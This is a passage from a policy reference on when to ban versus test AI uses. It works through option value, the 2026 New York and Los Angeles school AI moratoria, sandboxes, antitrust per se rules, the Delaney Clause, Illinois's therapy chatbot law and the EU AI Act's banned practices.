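How much harder depends on how long the ban has to last. Suppose there is a 5% chance at the end of each year that the legislature repeals the ban and puts nothing in its place. Over ten years, the ban will be out of force about 20% of the time on average, which makes it worth about −0.28 per model. Testing is then better unless officials overrule more than about 25% of the refusals based on the test. Repeal does much less damage if the legislature would replace the ban with a test.

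A ban may last longer than a decision to refuse a model after testing it. Repealing a statute takes a public vote, whereas an official may be able to quietly approve a model that failed. An early ban also keeps an industry from forming around the use, so fewer people have jobs or savings that depend on it. Similarly, a law against building on a flood plain means that no residents are there to ask for a dam. This second effect is weaker for general-purpose AI, because its developers can spend money earned from other uses on lobbying to lift the ban.

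A ban that holds also keeps out good models. In the running example, the loss is 0.10 units for every model that an honest regulator would have tested, and developers have no reason to build a chatbot that could pass. The legislature should therefore first consider whether it can commit to the test result instead. It could write the pass mark into the statute, give the testing body power to block a model, and allow no waivers. Overruling a failure would then require the same public vote as repealing a ban. The two commitments would be about equally easy to undo, so testing would be better. If these measures cut q from 20% to 2%, the value of testing would rise from −0.20 to +0.07.

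Developers would then have a reason to lobby for an easier test. The test becomes worthless once it passes more than 11.25% of unacceptable models, and a legislature could let that happen through a series of technical changes that few voters would notice. A pass mark is easier to defend when it is a number that outsiders can check, such as the required catch rate in the eye disease trial. For AI therapy, where experts disagree on what a good answer is, the legislature may find it easier to keep a ban than any particular test.

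## What a ban prevents people from learning

If a ban lasts, people may never find out whether it was right, because nobody can observe how the banned use would have turned out. A regulator can usually decide again next year, and may know more by then. Whether this chance to reconsider favours a ban today depends mainly on whether the regulator could withdraw permission later, and on whether people will learn more even if nobody uses the technology.

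### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Society can leave a wild area alone and build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, a positive expected value isn't enough to justify building now, because building gives up the chance to decide with better knowledge. Economists call the value of that chance "option value".

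In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points out that people may discover some of a technology's harms only by using it. If they can also stop using it, uncertainty about the harms may be a reason to start using it sooner.

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow AI models in a use context in each of two years. All the models use the same technology, which is either acceptable and brings 1 unit of benefit a year, or unacceptable and does 2 units of damage a year. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance it is acceptable. A year of use then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so a regulator who could learn nothing more would ban it for both years.

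Now suppose the regulator can learn the truth by the start of the second year. The table gives the expected value over both years.

| How the regulator learns | Can it withdraw permission? | Ban in year one | Allow in year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives with time | Yes | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| The answer comes only from use | Yes | 0 | +0.4 |
| The answer arrives with time | No | +0.6 | −0.4 |
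| The answer comes only from use | No | 0 | −0.4 |

The first two rows differ only in where the knowledge comes from, but this changes which choice is better. In the first row, a laboratory will settle the question whatever the regulator does, so it is better to wait and then allow the technology if it proves acceptable. In the second row, the regulator learns nothing under a ban, so it will face the same expected loss next year and ban the technology again. It does better to allow the technology now, accepting a loss of 0.2 in the first year for a 60% chance of a good second year.

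The probability that justifies permission changes too. With nothing to learn, the technology must have at least a 67% chance of being acceptable. If the answer arrives with time and permission is irreversible, the bar rises to 80%, which is Arrow and Fisher's effect. If the answer comes only from use and permission is reversible, the bar falls to 50%. In the last case, the regulator should allow the technology when

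p/(1 − p) > L/((1 + δ)B),

where δ is the weight on the second year (1 in this example). The benefit counts in both years because the regulator keeps a good technology, while the loss counts once because it withdraws a bad one. (Gans's draft gives the condition in other symbols, with what appears to be a sign error.)

Over a longer period, this can justify a large risk. With ten years of equal weight, the right-hand side becomes L/(10B). If the 20% in the running example were the chance that the whole technology is acceptable, the regulator should allow it for a year to find out when L = 2, but not when L = 50. The calculation assumes that any harm would show up within a year and that the regulator would then withdraw the technology, which would be doubtful once clinics had laid off their therapists.

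Full use may not be necessary to learn whether a model is harmful. If a pilot with 5% of the users gave a reliable answer, it would lead to a loss of 0.01 in the first year but be worth 0.59 overall, nearly as much as an answer obtained without any loss. But Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of users included. A 5% pilot would then miss the harm 19 times out of 20, and a clean result would raise the regulator's confidence that the model is safe only from 60% to 61%.

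Scale also matters when nobody can reverse adoption. Under Gans's assumption, a regulator who is 70% confident should start with about 58% of full use, and one who is 65% confident with about 46%. If they expected to learn nothing, the first would allow full use and the second would ban the technology. At 60% confidence, a ban is best even with the chance to learn.

### When better science favours restraint

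Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000) that the prospect of better science doesn't always favour restraint, even when waiting is possible. In their model, people consume something, such as a polluting fuel, whose effects build up and may do damage later. If scientists will soon discover how bad the damage is, people can cut back in time, which makes it safer to consume more today. But people who dislike an uncertain future also want to keep something in reserve.

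For a common family of utility functions, the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence, −u‴/u″, is more than twice risk aversion, −u″/u′. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save. If u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition is γ < 1. Economists often use values of γ above 1, which would favour more consumption now. Irreversibility is a separate reason for restraint. The model is about how much to consume, so it doesn't apply directly to the choice between banning and allowing, but it does mean that "we will soon know more" is not a sufficient argument for a ban.

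Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that speeds up growth in many sectors but that people may misuse. They find that society should adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves, presumably because a mistake would do more damage. They also find that one rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, which supports deciding use by use. As Gans notes, however, society in their model learns over time whether or not anybody adopts the technology. Their case for delay is therefore weaker for harms that only use would reveal.

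### Caps that work whatever the developer learns

A regulator may not know what a developer has learned or will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best worst case across every way the developer might learn. They assume that the developer wants to go further than the regulator would, and that nobody can undo development. The rule they find is a fixed fee and a hard cap, with no additional tax on each step below the cap.

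Below the cap, the developer can respond freely to bad news, because whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The cap deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same belief would not be. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit if it is acceptable and 2 units of damage if it is not, and the developer receives all of the benefit but bears only a quarter of the damage. The developer will continue as long as the technology has at least a 33% chance of being acceptable, whereas society needs 67%. With a tax instead of a cap, the worst case can be unboundedly bad. The danger is greatest when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic, because every year without a disaster makes the developer more confident.

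In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also let the regulator learn by waiting. The best rule is then to limit how far the technology can scale up in each period and to adjust that limit as the regulator learns more. Among the rules with the best worst case, this is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

A ban caps use at zero. In this model, that is right only if the regulator would still choose no use after accounting for what people would learn from starting small. The model requires the regulator to be able to measure the scale of use and enforce the cap. It also requires the regulator to start with the same beliefs as the developer, which real regulators often won't.

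### Easterbrook's asymmetry

The American law professor Frank Easterbrook argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning a business practice than about wrongly allowing one. If a court allows a practice that creates a monopoly, the high prices attract competitors, who eventually wear the monopoly down. If a court condemns a useful practice, the precedent stops every other firm from using it, and the benefits may never return.

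Wrongly banning an AI system also leaves less evidence than wrongly permitting one. If a state permits a harmful therapy chatbot, there will be complaints, hospital records and lawsuits to examine, but if it bans a good one, there will be no record of its use. OpenAI's method of replaying real use would therefore have no conversations to work with.

Errors that leave evidence are likely to end sooner. Suppose a wrong permission does 2 units of damage a year and the regulator has a 50% chance each year of discovering and ending it. It will last two years on average and do 4 units of damage. A wrong ban that prevents only 1 unit of benefit a year, but has a 5% chance each year of ending, will last 20 years on average and prevent 20 units. The ratio of damage from the permission to benefit lost to the ban is then 0.2, compared with 2 for a single year.

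This reasoning fails if the harm is irreversible, because discovering why a client died doesn't undo the death. It also fails if the harm is hard to detect. If the regulator has only a 5% chance each year of noticing the damage, a wrong permission also lasts 20 years on average and does 40 units of damage, so the ratio is 2 again.

Harm to learning can be hard to see. In a review of research on AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University report that students often enjoy learning more with AI, even when they learn no more. They describe an exploratory analysis by Contractor and Reyes, in which American college students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones, but lost the advantage on a later essay written without AI. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have thought AI was helping.

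Permitted use still produces data that researchers can study. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work is in the same review, studied a mathematics platform with text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. This comparison was possible only because students were using ChatGPT, but someone still had to think of making it.

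Easterbrook's argument is also weaker for local bans. Unlike a precedent that binds a whole country, a school district's ban leaves neighbouring districts free to try the deployment, and the district can learn from their results. But districts can't learn this way if they all wait for another to go first.

### The school moratoria of 2026

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States stopped most or all of their students from using generative AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) attributes both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools.

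New York's moratorium lasts one school year and covers children from age two to eighth grade. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) puts their number at nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of the students in the system. Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in pilots of five approved tools, with a trained teacher present and in at most five classes per school. Students will use Quill, which supports close reading, for no more than 15 minutes a week, and the mathematics tool Edia for no more than 20. There are exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and career courses such as computer science.

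The Los Angeles school district went further, blocking generative AI on its own devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. It cannot stop them from using AI for schoolwork on personal devices. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after some training. The district told K-12 Dive that the restriction will hold while it reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. A committee will make recommendations by the end of the school year, but reports of the announcement don't mention a pilot.

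Both districts have imposed a similar ban before, when they blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May, and Los Angeles was considering a looser policy by August. ChatGPT was less than a year old, so neither district can have had much evidence about its effects on learning.

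Somewhat more evidence is available now. By the end of June 2026, Walker and colleagues had collected 1,686 papers, of which 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or used a similar design, but only 32 met the standard, so a lack of trials only partly explains the shortage. Most of the research on students took place in universities, but the latest round included five strong studies of students using AI in American schools, where the previous review had found none. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently, and no study showed whether gains last.

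### Whether the districts will learn enough

New York's ban still allows some learning from use, but that learning will come from older students than the ones the moratorium is meant to protect. A pilot with 16-year-olds can show whether Quill helps them read, but it provides little evidence about eight-year-olds, who are still learning to read.

The pilot is large enough to detect a small effect. Suppose 400 classes of 25 students used each of the five tools while 400 similar classes waited a year. If a tenth of the variation in scores were between classes, the trial of each tool would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that moved a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

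The district needs a fair comparison between schools with and without a pilot. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says that any high school may apply for a pilot and that officials will judge each application individually. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers, so their students might do better even without the pilot. A lottery among the applicants would remove this problem with little extra effort. The district has said only that it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". Campaigners for a moratorium told Mills Rodrigo they were concerned about the lack of metrics for evaluating tools. The district's existing software review covers privacy and security, and the district hopes to add effectiveness later.

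The coalition that will advise New York also has little time, because it has to report in April 2027, about seven months into the school year. By then, a student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week will have spent only seven or eight hours on it. That might be enough to find a small effect on reading, but it can't show whether students keep the gain or what happens to those who use a chatbot for an hour every evening.

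The ban itself could also produce evidence. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, reports that New York has dropped more than 38 classroom programs or switched off their AI features, including those of the reading program Amira. Researchers could compare the progress of children who lost Amira with that of similar children in districts that kept it. The comparison would measure only the effect of AI at school, because many students who use AI for schoolwork can continue at home without a teacher. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

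Los Angeles will have to rely more on what others find out. That may be reasonable, since most American districts still allow some use, and the number of strong studies rose from 20 to 52 in nine months of new publications. But if studies of students in American schools keep appearing at the same rate, there will be only about ten by the time the committee finishes. They will also cover whichever tools and ages researchers chose to study. Los Angeles could get a more useful answer by randomly choosing a few hundred classes to use one approved tool.

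Some supporters of the bans would object to any such trial with young children. Robert Carroll, a New York legislator who will sit on the city's advisory panel, says education should not involve "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". The objection is strong if the tool might do lasting damage, such as by stopping a child from learning to write. It is weaker if children use the tool for a few minutes a week with a teacher watching, especially if the same children would otherwise use a chatbot alone. If the district never runs a trial, it will have no trial results to consider when it eventually has to lift or extend the ban.

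### End dates, review triggers and sandboxes

A moratorium sets a date for reconsidering a ban, but it doesn't produce any knowledge by itself. In the two-year example, a regulator who has learned nothing by the second year still expects that permitting the deployment would lose 0.2 units a year. Letting the ban lapse automatically would then do harm, while renewing it automatically could keep it in place for decades through inertia. A longer moratorium has the same weakness. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, which would leave time to follow students after a trial, but only if somebody runs one.

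A review trigger reopens the question when a particular event occurs. A district could promise to reconsider its ban once two randomised trials with students aged 11 to 14 had found gains that lasted a year. This ties the decision to evidence and makes it harder for officials to reverse a ban just because the public mood has changed, as may have happened in 2023. But if every district with such a rule also forbids the trials, the evidence may never be gathered and the rule amounts to a permanent ban, so the law needs an exemption for research.

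A regulatory sandbox produces evidence through a limited trial. Kaivanto argues that a regulator can limit the trial's length and scale to keep possible losses small enough that waiting and monitoring is better than either a ban or general permission. In the harsher version of the running example, where L is 50, a sandbox with a thousandth of the users would have an expected loss of about 0.04 units. Learning whether the model was acceptable would be worth 0.20 units, so a sandbox that revealed this would be better than a ban, even though the ordinary test was worthless. A sandbox would not work for very rare harms, which such a small trial would probably miss, or for harms that spread beyond the people in the trial.

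Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications but not general-purpose models. A regulator who can't list the harms that a model's open-ended uses might cause can't tell whether a sandbox is keeping those harms small. New York's choices roughly fit this argument. Quill and Edia each have a narrow purpose, while Hidalgo reports that the district blocks ChatGPT and Claude in every grade. A regulator could still run a sandbox for a general-purpose model in one use context, but the result would apply only to that context. A chatbot that helped students with 15 minutes of close reading in class might still write their essays at home.

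## Where to draw the boundary of a banned use

A legislature that bans a use has to describe it in words, and the words never cover exactly the cases that do harm. Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they often bother customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a calm dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out a man shouting into his phone.

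Better drafting can reduce this mismatch but not remove it. If the doorman could admit any dog that seemed quiet and turn away any guest who seemed loud, the restaurant would have replaced its rule with case-by-case evaluation. Where an AI ban covers too much, it blocks acceptable models, and where it covers too little, it leaves unacceptable models in use untested.

### Harm prevented and good lost

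Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give two ratios for weighing the harm a restriction prevents against the benefits lost. They write about deliberate misuse, such as fraud, and mostly about limits on what AI can do and who can use it. The ratios work equally well for a ban on a use and for accidental harm.

Value ratio = (number of harmful uses / number of good uses) × (average harm / average benefit)

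Targetedness ratio = (share of harmful uses caught / share of good uses caught) × (average effect on harmful uses caught / average effect on good uses caught)

If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits. (One sentence in the paper defines the second ratio the other way up, but the formula is right.)

Suppose 10,000 people talk to chatbots about their feelings. The conversations harm 1,000 of them by 6 units each and help the other 9,000 by 1 unit each, so the value ratio is (1,000/9,000) × 6 = 0.67. The table compares three bans, assuming for now that everyone obeys them and nobody finds a substitute.

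| What the law bans | Harmful uses caught | Good uses caught | Harm prevented | Good lost | Product of the ratios | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbot conversations about feelings | 100% | 100% | 6,000 | 9,000 | 0.67 | −3,000 |
| Chatbots offered as therapy | 60% | 20% | 3,600 | 1,800 | 2 | +1,800 |
| Chatbots offered as therapy to people in crisis | 30% | 2% | 1,800 | 180 | 10 | +1,620 |

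Narrowing the ban from all conversations about feelings to therapy products turns a net loss into a net gain. Narrowing it again to crisis products raises the product of the ratios to 10 but lowers the net gain. A legislature can therefore use that product to tell whether a ban is better than no rule, but not which ban is best. To choose between boundaries, it should compare the harm each extension prevents with the benefit it loses. Extending the ban from crisis products to all therapy products prevents another 1,800 units of harm and loses another 1,620 units of benefit, which is just worthwhile. Extending it further to every conversation about feelings prevents another 2,400 units of harm but loses another 7,200 units of benefit.

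A test can be much better targeted than a definition. The test in the running example stops 95% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a targetedness ratio of 9.5, while the ban on therapy products has a ratio of 3. But some categories contain so little good use that precision hardly matters. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an app that edited pictures of people to remove their clothes. Banning all such apps would sacrifice few benefits.

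### Evasion and substitution

Companies can get around a ban by relabeling a product, such as from "AI therapy" to "wellness companion". The legislature can respond by defining the banned use by what the product does, but a definition broad enough to cover every disguised product will also cover more products that are harmless.

If a law forbids AI from making a decision alone, a company can add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. A manager who approves 400 job rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An inspector can't tell much from how often the manager disagrees with the software, because the software may usually be right. The inspector would learn more by slipping in some plainly bad recommendations and counting how many the manager catches, which evaluates the manager rather than the model.

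General-purpose models are harder to deal with, because users can ask for a banned use that the provider may never have offered. If the law requires the provider to block such requests, the provider needs a filter, and filters are over- and under-inclusive too. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a filter on an image generator might refuse any prompt containing "breast stroke" but accept a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. They think providers could do better by looking for suspicious patterns across many of a user's requests.

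They also warn that very precise rules help people who want to stay just outside them, much as drivers slow down only near speed cameras they know about. Vaguer wording makes evasion riskier but brings back the guesswork that Kaplow associates with standards.

Evasion lowers the "effect" term in the targetedness ratio. Suppose half of the people the ban on therapy products would have protected switch to a relabelled product that harms them just as much. The ban then prevents 1,800 units of harm instead of 3,600, which only equals the benefit lost, assuming the people who were benefiting still lose their chatbots.

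The effect of a ban depends as much on what people switch to as on how many switch. If all 600 people at risk moved to an unregulated chatbot that did each of them 7 units of harm instead of 6, the ban would add 600 units of harm. The substitute may also be a person. A state that bans software for scoring parole applicants still has to decide whom to release, and a hurried parole board may be less consistent than the software was. Substitution can also make a ban less harmful, because someone who loses a good therapy chatbot may find a good therapist, though many people won't in a state with a shortage of therapists.

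### Practices that are illegal without inquiry

American courts have drawn boundaries of this kind in antitrust law for more than a century. The text of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every agreement "in restraint of trade", but since 1911 courts have read it as forbidding only unreasonable ones. They judge most practices by the "rule of reason", which means examining the effects in each case. A few practices are illegal "per se", which means that a company proven to have engaged in one can't defend itself by showing that the effects were good.

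The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) shows how strict a categorical ban can be. About 1,750 doctors, roughly 70% of those practising in the county, had voted on the maximum fees they would charge patients with certain insurance plans. The doctors said the caps had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Arizona said the doctors kept raising the caps, which pushed fees up. The Court assumed the doctors were right about the disputed facts and still ruled against them, by four votes to three, because competitors had agreed on prices.

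The Court reasoned that once experience lets judges predict with confidence that the rule of reason would condemn a practice, they can hold it unlawful without a full inquiry. It accepted that this would invalidate some agreements that a full inquiry might have shown to be reasonable, for the sake of business certainty and cheaper litigation.

The doctors also argued that courts had little experience with the health care industry. The Court answered that it had plenty of experience with price fixing, and that the same rule applied to every industry. But in a footnote it agreed that judges need considerable experience with a type of practice before they create a new per se rule. The outcome therefore depends on how one describes the practice. Legislators have generations of experience with therapy chatbots if these count as unlicensed therapy, but hardly any if they count as a new kind of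 software.

*An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop 2017) uses decision theory to explain per se rules, building on a 1999 article by Salop and Frederick Beckner. A court starts with a presumption about a category of conduct, which works like a prior probability, and then may hear evidence about the particular case. Suppose conduct in the category is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and allowing harmful conduct is as bad as banning beneficial conduct. The company should then win only if its evidence is more than twice as likely to arise from beneficial conduct as from harmful conduct. This is the earlier threshold for a useful pass when L equals B.

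Salop argues that a court should refuse to hear evidence when the presumption is strong and the available evidence is too unreliable to overcome it. Hearing the evidence would take time and money, and a judge or jury who misread it might make more mistakes than if they had relied on the presumption alone. But excluding evidence makes no sense if it is reliable and can be obtained without unreasonable time or money.

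Salop also recommends narrow categories, because they allow stronger presumptions and lead to fewer errors. A version of the running example shows why. Suppose an unacceptable model does 10 units of damage and 20% of all therapy chatbots are acceptable, so even a pass on the test can't justify deployment. Now suppose that a quarter of the chatbots are for mild anxiety, and 65% of those are acceptable, while only 5% of the rest are. For the anxiety chatbots, the odds that a model is acceptable after a pass are about 33 to 1, well above the 10 to 1 that deployment requires, and a free test is worth 0.41 units per model. For the others, the odds after a pass are slightly below 1 to 1. The legislature should test the first group and ban the second, even though banning both looked right when it treated them as one category.

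Under a per se rule, a defendant can only argue that its conduct falls outside the banned category. Salop distinguishes this argument, which undermines a presumption, from evidence that the conduct did no harm, which offsets it. A per se rule excludes only the second, so lawyers concentrate on what the category covers. A company in Illinois can't avoid the therapy ban by showing that its chatbot works, but it can try to show that its product isn't therapy.

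### Resale prices, 1911 to 2007

In 1911, in *Dr. Miles*, the Supreme Court made it illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree with its distributors on a minimum resale price. The Court had little experience of antitrust law and didn't examine the economic effects in detail. It relied on a common-law rule against restricting what buyers may do with their property, and cited a treatise from 1628.

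The U.S. Supreme Court ended the rule in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin, which made Brighton belts and handbags, refused to supply shops that sold them below its suggested prices. When a Texas shop cut its prices by 20%, Leegin stopped supplying it, and the shop sued. Leegin had an economist ready to testify that its policy helped competition. But the trial judge excluded the testimony because it was irrelevant under a per se rule, and the jury found for the shop.

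The Supreme Court overruled *Dr. Miles* by five votes to four. The majority accepted that minimum prices can help manufacturers or shops run a cartel, but found that they can also benefit customers. A shop that pays for trained staff and demonstrations may lose customers to a discounter that provides neither, and a minimum price preserves the shop's incentive to offer these services. Because the practice was not always or almost always harmful, it didn't belong in the per se category. The majority added that saving courts time and money could not by itself justify a per se rule.

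Manufacturers had meanwhile found ways around the ban. From 1919, the Court allowed a manufacturer to announce its prices and refuse to supply anyone who ignored them, as long as there was no agreement. Some manufacturers therefore discussed prices with their shops only through lawyers, or dropped long-standing shops over small violations without asking for an explanation. A manufacturer could also open its own shops and set any price it liked, which removes price competition between sellers of the brand. The majority thought customers paid more because of these second-best arrangements.

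Some of the evidence about the banned practice came from states that had allowed it. Congress let states permit minimum resale prices between 1937 and 1975, and by the end 36 of the 50 did. Justice Breyer's dissent cites a comparison by the Department of Justice, which argued that the practice had raised prices by 19% to 27%. The majority replied that higher prices alone don't show harm, because customers may have been getting better service.

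When the Supreme Court lifted the ban, it left lower courts to work out a structured test for judging each case, according to Lambert (2010) in *A decision-theoretic rule of reason for minimum resale price maintenance*. The decision changed only federal law, so each state then had to decide whether to keep its own ban, as a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), pointed out. *The Rule of Reason as a Discovery Procedure* (Manne, 2021) responds to Ramsi Woodcock's argument that rule-of-reason cases now cost so much, and enforcement agencies have so little money, that the rule amounts to a general exemption. If Woodcock is right, a legislature that replaces an AI ban with a case-by-case test should fund the test first.

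### Cancer at any dose

The Delaney Clause, part of a 1958 law on food additives, prohibits the FDA from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. A 1960 law applied the same rule to colourings. The ban still requires some evaluation, because regulators have to test an additive to find out whether the clause applies. But once a suitable test has found cancer, evidence about the dose or about differences between rats and people can't get the additive approved. In Salop's terms, a company can undermine the presumption but can't offset it.

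In 1958 this was reasonable, because nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe. The clause's wording stayed the same, but it came to cover more substances as laboratories tested more chemicals at high doses and chemists learned to detect smaller traces. In the 1980s, the FDA tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics and external medicines despite the clause. It had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

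Such a rule led the FDA to propose banning the popular sweetener saccharin in 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats on very high doses. Critics compared the dose to drinking 800 cans of diet soda a day. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had already removed its main rival, cyclamate, so the likely substitute was sugar. Diabetics and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the suspension while scientists found that the tumours came from a process in rats' bladders that doesn't seem to occur in people, and it dropped the label in 2000.

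The clause applied to pesticide residues in processed food, so it could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones that regulators had approved under earlier rules. In 1992 another appeals court refused to allow an exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, with an extra margin of safety for children. Regulators then had to estimate the risk of each pesticide, which was more work but let them compare a new product with the one it would replace.

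The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and some medicines, because it had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said that the hormonal process responsible doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence didn't show a risk to people, but the law still required it to revoke the approval. It had banned the dye from cosmetics and external medicines in 1990 but allowed it in food for another 35 years. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using it.

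Little is lost by banning Red No. 3, because other dyes can replace it. Saccharin had no comparable substitute, and Congress blocked a ban on it almost at once. Like the Red No. 3 ban, an AI ban that ignores all later evidence will probably last while few people miss the banned product, whether or not the evidence still supports the ban.

### The Illinois line around therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the therapy law from the start of this reference, draws its boundary by task. The table shows which tasks a licensed therapist may use AI for, regardless of the model.

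| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and insurance claims | Allowed |
| Tracking clients' progress in anonymised data | Allowed if a licensed professional reviews it |
| Support work, such as notes, when the therapist records or transcribes the session | Allowed only with the client's written consent |
| Writing treatment plans | Forbidden unless the therapist reviews and approves them |
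| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Forbidden |
| Holding therapeutic conversations with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The last prohibition has no exception for review by the therapist, so on its face it covers software that reads a client's messages and warns the therapist of a rising risk of suicide, which is probably among the more useful things AI could do in a clinic. The rule about treatment plans is too loose, since the Act doesn't specify how carefully the therapist must read a plan before approving it. The Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a "licensed professional", apparently by mistake, and so, read alone, would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all.

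Whether the Act covers a company's chatbot depends largely on how the company labels it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, but it exempts public self-help materials that don't "purport to offer therapy". A regulator could argue that a wellness chatbot is therapy, while its maker could argue that it is self-help material. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of one app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started calling it a chatbot for self-care.

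Supporters see the law as ordinary consumer protection. Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025) quotes Hernandez, who championed the bill, comparing AI therapy to a diagnosis of stomach pain from someone who pretends to have medical training, or from "some chatbot imitating a real doctor". The comparison fits a company that passes its chatbot off as a therapist. But the Act also forbids the use of a chatbot when a licensed therapist chooses it, tells the client what it is and reads the transcripts, and the comparison fits that case much less well.

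Critics say the law restricts the wrong products. The Associated Press reported that the maker of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, had blocked it in Illinois and told users there that the law left less regulated chatbots free to do harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but the text of the Act supports the complaint. Its ban on therapeutic conversations binds licensed professionals and covers only a "clinical or professional setting". People in Illinois can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is probably outside the rest of the Act if it never claims to offer therapy.

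Illinois also acted on less experience than the Supreme Court would want for a new per se rule. It had the news stories and few trials to go on. One of the first trials, published by Dartmouth College researchers in March 2025, found that people with depression improved more after four weeks with a purpose-built chatbot than people on a waiting list did. The researchers watched the conversations and could step in, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised product would be safe. But it suggests that supervised chatbots, which the Act groups with unsupervised ones, belong in a separate category with a higher prior.

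The legislature could fix part of this by exempting research trials and letting licensed therapists use chatbots if they review the conversations. Covering the general-purpose chatbots that people use at home would be much harder. A ban wide enough to include them would resemble the one in the first row of the table of three bans, which also stops thousands of conversations that were helping people.

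## How the EU AI Act divides banned uses from tested uses

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, separates banned uses of AI from high-risk uses across the European Union. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. Article 6 and Annex III identify high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants, which must meet set requirements before a company sells or uses them.

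The EU AI Act allows the high-risk uses listed in Annex III under certain conditions, though people often speak of them as banned. For example, a company may sell software that ranks job applicants as long as it manages the risks, trains the software on suitable data, keeps records, lets people oversee the software and tests its accuracy. Annex III is therefore a precedent for basing the amount of checking a system needs on its context of use. Only Article 5, which lists the banned uses, is a precedent for ruling out a use.

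The same software can fall under either list. An employer may not use cameras to work out which members of staff are bored. The AI Act does let a shop watch its customers' faces for boredom, although the system will have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. (Privacy law may still stop the shop.)

### The reasons behind the eight original bans

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the banned practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". This argument is based on rights, and the legislators did not calculate the value of a test. The table follows the text of Article 5 on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The middle column is an interpretation. It matches each ban with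 the reason for not testing that seems to support it best.

| Banned practice | Best reason for not testing | What takes a system outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | A more effective system does more harm | Significant harm is unlikely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | A more effective system does more harm | Significant harm is unlikely |
| Social scoring | The harm comes from how people use the score | The treatment is relevant to the conduct and in proportion to it |
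| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | People have a right to be judged on what they have done | The system supports a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
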